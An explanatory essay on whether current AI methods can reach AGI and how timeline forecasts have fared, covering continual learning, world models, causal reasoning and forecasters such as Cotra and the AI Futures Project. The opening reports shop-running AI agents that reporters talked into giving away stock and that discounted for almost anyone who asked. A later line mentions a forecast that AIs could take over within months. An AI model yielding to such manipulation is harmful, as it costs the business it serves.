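Andon Labs and Anthropic also put a Claude model in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. It found suppliers and took unusual orders, but it turned down $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. The shop lost money at first, but with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, it later made a profit in most weeks. But when *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar system in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its stock, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

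These were single trials with models that developers have since replaced, so today's systems may well do better. The length of the plan was seldom the problem. Ordering and selling drinks takes fewer steps than many puzzles that language models can now solve, but unlike those puzzles, it involves dealing with customers who want a discount.

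## Whether new learning methods are needed

Many critics of deep learning think it lacks something that no amount of data or computing power will supply. If they are right, both the compute argument and the extrapolation from test scores fail for any task that requires what is missing. A critic has to show both that current methods lack an ability and that they can't do the task without it, because there may be another way to do the task. People who can't recognise faces, for instance, often identify their friends by voice.

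### Learning on the job

If a manager corrects a new employee's mistake on Monday, the employee will usually remember on Tuesday. Language models don't learn this way. Developers freeze a model's weights before release, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that the model then learns nothing from its conversations. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this limitation is a major obstacle to general AI, because much of a worker's value comes from what they learn over months.

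Developers could keep training a model after release, but it would tend to lose what it had already learned. A network stores many facts in the same weights, so changing those weights to add one fact can damage many others. Researchers described this "catastrophic forgetting" in 1989. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, brains avoid it because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that barely overlap, while the cortex changes slowly.

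O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured this forgetting in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They trained a small model on twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked it new questions about the first nineteen. The model got 1% right when they had taught each fact by repeating a single sentence, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples per fact. The original model got 91% right when the relevant fact was in its prompt, though the marking was more lenient.

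How well the model retained a fact depended mainly on how it was taught later facts. It also retained some knowledge of facts it could no longer answer questions about. In the repeated-sentence runs, when the model failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. Better training could therefore reduce forgetting substantially, but training facts into the weights is still much less reliable than giving the model a note.

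Commercial systems mostly rely on notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes both kinds of learning with one equation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the harness stores outside them, e is new experience and U is the update rule. Today's assistants change s but not θ. They can keep a long history in the context window, which held about 25 novels' worth of text in one Gemini model. They can also search a database and copy the relevant passages into the context. Transformer compares such a model to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

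Notes work well for recording a supplier's deadline or the layout of a database, but less well for skills that people find hard to put into words, such as sensing when a customer is about to leave.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested how much experience helps. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, and halfway through, the names change. They ran each system with and without access to its past work and calculated

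gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If an agent scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain would be 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained an average of 25.4%. Special memory software often did worse than plain history. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% from its full history, which cost $18 per run, but only 8.6% from a memory system that cost $63. Agents often stuck to an early mistake even after feedback showed it was wrong.

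*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests newer models on 120 job-like tasks, each with five levels. An agent has to pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding harness, cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would clear 46% and finish 24%, so these totals are not evidence that agents improved as they went along. But later levels may be harder, which would hide some learning.

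The clearest progress is on a board game benchmark, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. An agent plays an obscure wilderness game ten times, taking notes, and is scored on the better of its last two games. To measure learning, Epoch compares this with the agent's score when it plays only two games. In July 2026, models gained nothing from the extra practice or got worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models achieved two or three more. The best models now average above the median of the people Epoch tested. Their weights were frozen throughout, so at least some of the earlier failure came from poor note-taking. This supports *When Memories Get Good*, an online essay that predicts better notes and longer contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

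Research on changing the weights themselves is less advanced. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one small model, and none worked well in every situation. Rewriting the model's instructions raised its score on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all the gain disappeared once the method moved on to biology. A method that keeps the model close to its earlier state preserved old skills, but when it was used to update some facts, it corrupted others that had not changed. Reinforcement learning handled changed facts best but did badly when the feedback was noisy, as in predicting share prices.

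Combining notes with weight changes looks promising. *Learning, Fast and Slow* reports that the combination needed as little as a third of the samples that reinforcement learning alone did, and caused less forgetting. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains a model to choose where in its own weights to store new text. Google's Nested Learning updates some parts of a network quickly and others slowly, but the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks Nested Learning probably just makes models forget a little less.

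Companies also have reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart says that customers trust a model because it works the same today as it did yesterday, and that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users.

The best test would be to give agents and new employees the same real job for six months and compare how much each improved. If agents with frozen weights kept improving for as long as people did, it would not matter much that their weights don't change. If they stopped improving after a few weeks while agents with changing weights kept improving, Patel would be right. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) is a step towards such a test. It measures how an agent's earlier machine-learning projects affect its later ones.

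Of the four proposals considered here, continual learning is the most likely to be a real gap, though not necessarily a permanent one. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, lists it among the unsolved problems, yet he expects AGI within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

### World models

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to one's own actions. Yann LeCun, who also makes the argument about compounding errors, thinks language models can't learn a good one because text leaves out most of what happens in the physical world. He doesn't think predicting every pixel of a video would work either. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and a network that tries will waste much of its capacity.

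His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of what comes next. In a version for robots, a network E turns the current picture x into a list of numbers, and a similar network E′ does the same for a later picture y. A third network, P, predicts the later list from the earlier one and the robot's action a. Training reduces the distance

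‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖.

The networks could make the distance zero without learning anything useful, by giving every picture the same list. One way to prevent this is to make E′ a slowly changing copy of E that gradient descent doesn't adjust directly. To plan, the robot compares possible sequences of actions and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

In 2025, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using the model in unfamiliar laboratories then picked up and placed new objects in about 65% to 80% of attempts. This is impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were short, and people had to supply pictures of the goal. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU CDS, November 2026) described newer work by LeCun and other researchers on a world model that adjusts while planning,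 for example when an object is lighter than expected.

Language models may already learn world models because doing so helps them predict text. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on only lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network's moves changed to match the altered board.

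But such models can be badly flawed. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York. It gave almost perfect directions, yet its answers implied a street map with roads that couldn't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This supports LeCun's view that planning requires a world model, but it doesn't show that JEPA is the only way to learn one. If an agent trained on text and with reinforcement learning can reach that range of goals, it has learned a world model too.

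To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would have to train a JEPA and a conventional model on the same data with the same amount of computation, and test both in unfamiliar surroundings. LeCun's case would be strong if the conventional model's errors persisted at every scale and the JEPA's did not. At present, his case is most convincing for robots and less so for planning that a person could do at a desk.

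### Symbolic structure

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system that combines symbols by rules has this ability automatically, because it builds both thoughts from the same parts. A neural network might learn one and not the other. They argued that a network that reliably had this ability would only be a way of running a symbolic system on different hardware.

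That last point matters more to a theory of the mind than to the claim about AI, because an engineer whose network had learned to handle symbols would not mind that it merely implemented them.

Gary Marcus gave a simple example of the problem around 2000. He trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. People shown these examples assume the rule is to copy the number. The network instead learned to always write 0 at the end, so it got odd numbers wrong. Marcus has since argued for hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit variables and rules.

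Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested people and an ordinary transformer on an invented language in 2023. If "zup" means a yellow circle and "dax fep" means three red ones, then "zup fep" should mean three yellow ones. Twenty-five people gave the expected answer about 81% of the time. The transformer, which had 1.4 million parameters, scored about 82% and made similar mistakes. Lake and Baroni had trained it on 100,000 small tasks, each with different rules, so that it had to learn how to combine new words.

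This is good evidence that a network can learn to be systematic without built-in symbols. But the same method failed completely on tests with longer answers or sentence structures than its training had covered. The network had learned to generalise only in the ways it was trained to, which is less than Fodor and Pylyshyn required.

A separate symbolic engine wasn't necessary even for competition mathematics, a task that seemed well suited to one. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems worked in formal languages and scored 28 points out of 42. A year later, the company's Gemini model wrote its proofs in ordinary language and scored 35.

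Leading systems often write and run computer programs, which are symbolic, and Marcus has claimed this as a success for the hybrid approach. Calling these systems hybrids is reasonable, but a language model can learn to use a programming tool through ordinary training, so their success doesn't show that a new learning method is needed.

A decisive test would give people and models a new set of rules and ask them to apply it to much longer examples than either had seen. Both should have pen and paper or an equivalent, since people also make mistakes without it. If models kept failing where people succeeded, no matter how much they had trained on other rules, Marcus's diagnosis would look right.

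### Cause and effect

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, distinguishes seeing from doing. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. He writes P(y | x) for the probability of y when we observe x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability when we make x happen.

Suppose a hospital gives a drug mostly to its sickest patients.

| Patients | Got the drug | Recovered with it | Recovered without it |
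|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe cases | 80 | 50% | 40% |
| 100 mild cases | 20 | 90% | 80% |

The drug helps both groups. Yet only 58% of the patients who took it recovered, compared with 72% of the others, because most of those who took it were very ill to begin with. If severity is the only thing that affects both treatment and recovery, the correct calculation is

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity),

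which gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. Without the drug it would be 60%. Someone who saw only who took the drug and who recovered couldn't work this out, however many patients there were. Pearl concluded in 2018 that deep learning, which he called curve fitting, was stuck at the level of seeing.

Pearl is right about the mathematical limit on what can be learned from passive observation, but text contains more than passive observations. Medical journals report the results of randomly assigning treatments, and repair manuals describe what happens if you turn a valve. Pearl has acknowledged that language models can get around his limit by learning from people who already understand the causes.

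Sceptics suspect that models only repeat causal statements they have read. In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested whether 17 language models could tell which causal claims follow from a list of correlations between unnamed variables, and the models did little better than chance. Those models were much older than today's, and the test measured formal reasoning, which has since improved greatly.

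Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind found more encouraging results the same year. They trained an agent only to imitate another agent's experiments. Given a new problem, the trained agent ran its own experiments and used the results, even when the problem involved causal links that had never appeared in its training.

Models also learn by acting. During reinforcement learning, a coding agent changes a line, runs the program and sees what happens, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. His argument rules out methods that only observe, so it doesn't rule out current methods, broadly defined. Doubt remains about settings where experiments are slow or can't be repeated. A café manager, for example, can't replay last month with different prices.

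One could settle the question by giving models and scientists an invented system with hidden causes, letting them run a fixed number of experiments on it, and then asking both to predict the effect of an action that neither had tried.

### The jump in late 2025

Recent history suggests that AI can keep improving despite these gaps. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop". Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin recalls that much of the industry had said agents needed continual learning or some other major change before they could do significant jobs. As far as he could tell, agents suddenly became useful without any progress on continual learning or world models. The best explanation he has found is that more data, computation and reinforcement learning made agents less likely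 to make an error at each step.

Coding is a favourable case, though. Software can check the results, and AI companies had made coding their top priority. A well-specified coding task also contains most of the information an agent needs, so an employee's slowly acquired knowledge of a business matters much less than in other work.

Wiblin himself stresses that agents are much worse at messier work. On a new test that simulates a month of work in fields such as product management, the leading model completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time. An AI manager at a café in Stockholm sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food and bought 120 eggs although the café couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

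He also reports a rule of thumb from METR. Of the tasks that a model completes half the time on average, it always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Random slips can't explain the tasks it never completes, so the model must lack something, which might be a skill that more training would supply or an ability that requires a new method. The jump of late 2025 refutes the claim that agents would be useless without a breakthrough, but it doesn't settle whether they can do whole jobs without one.

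### What counts as the same method

Laboratories will keep changing their systems while this argument continues. If a laboratory adds a missing component and its system reaches human level, both sides may claim to have been right. The table shows how well the claim about current methods would hold up if a particular addition proved necessary.

| Necessary addition | If "current methods" means pre-training alone | If it includes reinforcement learning and extra computation in use |
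|---|---|---|
| Better notes, learned through reinforcement learning | Failed | Succeeded |
| Weight changes after release, using known training methods | Failed | Succeeded |
| Weight changes after release, using a new kind of algorithm | Failed | Failed |
| A JEPA trained by gradient descent | Failed | Unclear, because the network is familiar but the training goal is not |
| General programming tools that a model learns to use | Failed | Succeeded |
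| Hand-written rules for each subject | Failed | Failed |

The claim is easy to refute on the narrow reading. If the broad reading counts anything that contains a neural network, though, almost no discovery could show that current methods had failed. The transformer, for example, was a new design in 2017, and people still describe it as a success for deep learning.

JEPA is the hardest case to classify. LeCun presents it as a break with language models, but it uses large networks, gradient descent and a lot of recorded data. Its success could fairly count as evidence for the prediction that deep learning would succeed, but not for the prediction that scaling up language models would be enough.

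A workable rule is that current methods succeeded if developers could have built the system in 2026 by spending more on training procedures they already had. If the system needed a procedure invented later, current methods failed, even if it was a neural network and arrived within a few years.

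## Forecasts of when, and how earlier ones fared

Researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI since at least the 1980s, and some of those dates have passed. The early predictions came from comparing computers with the brain.

### Dates from brain hardware

In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists these forecasts with two others from around 2000, one by Ray Kurzweil and one by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Both expected AGI in the late 2020s. All three forecasters based their dates on the number of operations a brain performs each second.

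Moravec's first forecast failed because fast enough hardware did not lead to the right software. It is too early to judge his later forecast, or those of Kurzweil and Legg.

The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, especially compared with what most people would probably have said at the time. A forecast of the late 2020s looked eccentric in 2000, and many AI researchers now consider it plausible. But so far these forecasts have only come to agree with other forecasts. It is also easy to remember the guesses from 2000 that look good today and forget the rest. Moravec, for example, used the method to give two dates thirty years apart.

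### Cotra's date and its largest error

Cotra's 2020 report estimated the cost of training, which the hardware forecasts had left out. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2052, though later summaries give dates from 2050 to 2053. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, and less to events in the world. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI systems that speed up AI research. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

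Most forecasters now expect AGI sooner than that. According to the retrospective, most of the difference comes from one input, the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, while John Crox's 2025 review put the growth at 10.7 times a year.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
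| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The figure of 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. (The value 3.6 appears twice in the table by coincidence.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but they ignored the possibility that companies would make each training run longer.

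Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model, and she had deliberately set her rate of progress below the published estimates.

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time needed to cross a gap of n orders of magnitude is

n / log₁₀(g) years.

The calculation gives 18.0 years for ten orders of magnitude at Cotra and Davidson's rate and 9.7 years at Crox's. The table shows how much each correction contributes.

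| Growth in effective compute per year | 6 orders of magnitude | 10 orders | 12 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times (original inputs) | 10.8 years | 18.0 years | 21.6 years |
| 4.7 times (new figure for physical compute only) | 9.0 years | 14.9 years | 17.9 years |
| 8.3 times (new figure for algorithms only) | 6.5 years | 10.9 years | 13.0 years |
| 10.7 times (both) | 5.8 years | 9.7 years | 11.7 years |

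Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, so ten orders of magnitude more is 3 × 10^33, close to the middle of Cotra's anchors. Developers would have reached that amount in 2038 at the old rate and would reach it around the end of 2029 at the new one. Both dates assume a constant rate. Cotra's own date was later than 2038 because she expected spending growth to slow after the first few years. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's full model, it gave 2030.

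Cotra's model also made early dates look much less likely than it should have, giving less than a 10% chance of AGI by the dates that are now typical medians. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that this happened because she used a single value for the growth of algorithmic efficiency instead of a range. Changing that value shortens the wait for ten orders of magnitude by about seven years, so a realistic range would have spread her dates much more widely.

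### Whether the corrected date supports the anchors

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* comes close to concluding that Cotra was right about the brain and wrong only about growth rates. It says her anchors match how far AI seems to have come and how far it still seems to have to go.

At Crox's rate, the largest training run grows tenfold in a little under a year, so almost any anchor gives a similar date. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of ten million, but the largest training run would reach them only seven years apart, in about 2027 and 2034. A guess of 10^33, made without considering brains, would give 2029. Even if AGI did arrive in 2030, that would be very weak evidence about which anchor was right, or whether brains were a sensible place to start.

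The year 2030 is still in the future. The corrected model agrees with current opinion, but many people who hold that opinion have seen the same growth figures, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

The retrospective also notes that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes her result. It leaves open whether this was the method working as intended or good luck. Luck seems at least as likely, because there is no reason for errors in an estimate based on the computation in a childhood to offset errors in one based on 600 million years of evolution.

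The correction is better evidence for the other half of Cotra's method, which forecast progress from growth in effective compute. Yudkowsky thought the whole method was unsound, but he had expected earlier dates than Cotra did.

### From brains to measured progress

The AI Futures Project no longer uses brains to estimate how much computation AGI needs. It thinks trends in what AI systems can do are now better evidence, so its forecasts take the second route to the conclusion.

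Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) that many readers took as a prediction of AGI in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that November explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can easily be later than the most likely year, because AGI might take many decades but can't arrive in the past.

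The group's main milestone is the "automated coder". An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone, which the group calls AGI, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a much higher standard than matching an ordinary adult.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, mostly because the group changed how it modelled AI's contribution to AI research, and less because of new evidence. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

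The main reason was that METR's time horizons had grown faster than they expected. But Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought the milestone requires. He had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Both figures were judgments that he could not have settled by measurement. Lifland's range better shows how uncertain these dates are. In December he gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085.

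Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to rely less on time horizons. They added two other methods, one that extrapolates AI companies' revenue and one that extrapolates "coding uplift", or how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

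5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which points to about May 2028. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest after an adjustment, the date would be late 2027. If uplift in August was only 1.04, the low end of what METR found in one study, the same formula gives the spring of 2030. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

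All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found mildly encouraging, though it admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. Since August it has assumed in its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slowed development, the milestone could arrive late without the forecast being wrong.

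The group also grades its own scenario, and estimates that AI has been progressing at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Some details were wrong, such as the prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

An October news item, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), gives a very different impression, reporting that Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The item dates this change to January, but he updated his forecasts twice between then and October, moving them earlier both times. It also gives his previous median as 2027, although according to the note on *AI 2027*, its authors' medians were somewhat later than that at publication. The 2034 figure can't be his date for the automated coder, which in January was late 2029,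 but it may refer to a later milestone.

In November, METR's report on AI research abilities led many forecasters to move their forecasts earlier again. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, they included the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano, who now expects very rapid progress and thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he disagrees with the AI Futures Project on this. He also thinks much of the change was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months.

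### What other forecasters expect

Some forecasts come from surveys. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts between 20 April and 11 May 2026, according to Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). Other forecasts come from individuals. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises an interview with Legg, and Tom's Guide reports what Demis Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine in October 2026.

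| Forecaster | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | An automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, late 2025 | AGI, on a mixture of definitions | 50% by 2030 |
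| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional across non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines that could take over every occupation completely | 2116 |

Metaculus and Manifold are websites where anyone can forecast events. The combined figure and the two AI Impacts dates come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

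The AI Impacts survey is weak evidence for either 2047 or 2116. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably take over every occupation, since an occupation consists of tasks. Yet the researchers' medians for these two events were 69 years apart. Their answers also depended heavily on whether they were asked for the probability of AGI by a given year or for the year by which AGI would reach a given probability. Many of them had probably not thought much about the question beforehand, and the survey took place before there were reasoning models or useful coding agents.

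More recently, a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a date of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, which its median member thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI is as likely as not would be somewhat later, because it would have to account for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

Voss reports that in a survey of 475 AI researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. As Voss describes it, the question was about a method, not a date, though people often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far off. A researcher could consistently answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2035 from a new kind of algorithm. Respondents may also have differed on whether "current approaches"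 meant pre-training alone or included reinforcement learning. Still, confidence in scaling was a minority view among these researchers, at least before the later progress in coding and mathematics.

In December 2025 Hassabis said AGI could be five to ten years away, and ten months later he said two to three. Without new information, his estimate of the wait should have fallen by only ten months, but it fell by three years at the near end and seven at the far end. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so exactly how his forecast changed is uncertain.

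He also sets an unusually hard test. According to Free Press Journal, a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 would have to discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives another version, in which the system knows only what people knew by 1901 and has to match Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Hardly any human could pass either version, so a system could fail the test and still be human-level in language, reasoning and planning by most other standards.

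Legg's forecast, by contrast, has barely changed. Around 2000, he expected AGI in the late 2020s, and IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* reports that in 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He reasoned that growing supplies of computing power and data would reward anyone who found algorithms that could use them. He thought a first step would be to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, which had already happened for text with GPT-3 in 2020. He expects full AGI, which would include achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after the minimal kind. The 2028 date makes his forecast unusually easy to check, but a 50% forecast is consistent with either outcome, so judging his probabilities would require a long series of such forecasts.

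### Definitions and claims that AGI has arrived

The forecasts in the table differ partly because their definitions differ. Outperforming top professionals at almost everything is much harder than doing what most people can do. But Legg expects only three to six years between minimal and full AGI, so definitions probably don't explain the whole 22-year gap between his date and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's. The panel's definition also limits cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost at least nine times what ARC Prize paid people per completed game, so the model would fail that limit even though it plays well.

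Nobody can grade a forecast that doesn't define what it predicts. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investment firm Air Street Capital, ended its October 2026 predictions with the words "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the report doesn't define AGI. This is odd, because Benaich grades his predictions every year and requires those with several conditions to meet all of them. By his own grading, two of the previous year's ten predictions were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

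Some people think AGI has already arrived. A commenter on the online post *AGI is Here* replied that the term was useful when AGI was far off but is no longer very informative. Borrowing a comparison from the philosopher Toby Ord, the commenter likened reaching AGI to hiking up into a cloud, where hikers notice that the view has gone but can't say at which step they entered the cloud.

These comparisons explain why people can look at the same system and disagree about the label. Some questions about arrival still have fairly clear answers, such as whether an AI can run a café at a profit for six months or learn a job as fast as a new employee. Forecasts about specific tasks like these can be proved wrong.

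### Who makes the forecasts

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to take a job at a company trying to build it, so the views of its staff are not a fair sample. Surveys of academics have a different bias, since many respondents work on other methods or don't follow the latest models closely. The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to company researchers' forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. It argues that if nobody inside these companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one will exist by then, so the fact that some do expect it is evidence in favour.

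Forecasters also influence each other. Kokotajlo set his doubling time for coding uplift at five months partly out of respect for the views of two other researchers, who thought progress was slower than the company surveys implied. This is sensible, but forecasts with similar dates may therefore provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

Hassabis is chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chairs DeepMind's board. Executives in his position benefit when investors expect AGI soon. Tom's Guide reports that he acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. Critics also have interests, especially if they are developing a rival method. This doesn't show that any forecast is wrong, but it is a reason to prefer forecasts whose inputs other people can inspect and change.

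### Whether AI will speed up its own development

Cotra's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) described how quickly one of her forecasts had gone out of date. On 14 January 2026 she had predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above 40. By late February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. She raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

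She still gave only a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, because research also takes judgment and creativity. But she could no longer find a trend that ruled it out.

Forecasts are uncertain partly because it is unclear how long a task AI must be able to complete. Cotra suggests that projects lasting months are mostly collections of shorter jobs. If so, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks might be able to sustain a project of any size, with some acting as managers. She doubts that this would work fully, because the people on a project also need a shared sense of the whole. Kokotajlo's requirement of one year is about 2,000 working hours, or 25 times as long. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, requiring 2,000 hours instead of 80 adds about a year and a half to a forecast.

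It is also unclear how much faster research would go. Wiblin thinks a company could replace all its researchers with AI and only double its rate of progress, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. Or progress might become ten or twenty times faster. One scenario assumes that AGI needs five more orders of magnitude of effective compute, that physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold each year, and that only algorithmic progress speeds up.

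| Pace of algorithmic progress | Time to cross five orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Crox's rate of 3.0 times a year | 4.8 years |
| Twice as fast | 3.3 years |
| Ten times as fast | 11 months |

Wiblin sees this as one of four disagreements that separate people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away. Another is how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, since excellent programming alone is clearly not enough. The other two are whether current models lack some crucial ability, and how far training on tasks with checkable answers improves performance on other work. He suspects AI companies know more about that last question from their own experiments, but they haven't published the results.

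His own forecast still covers a wide range, although he is well informed. In July 2026 he could imagine fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought it plausible in 2028, but he also saw a very real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.
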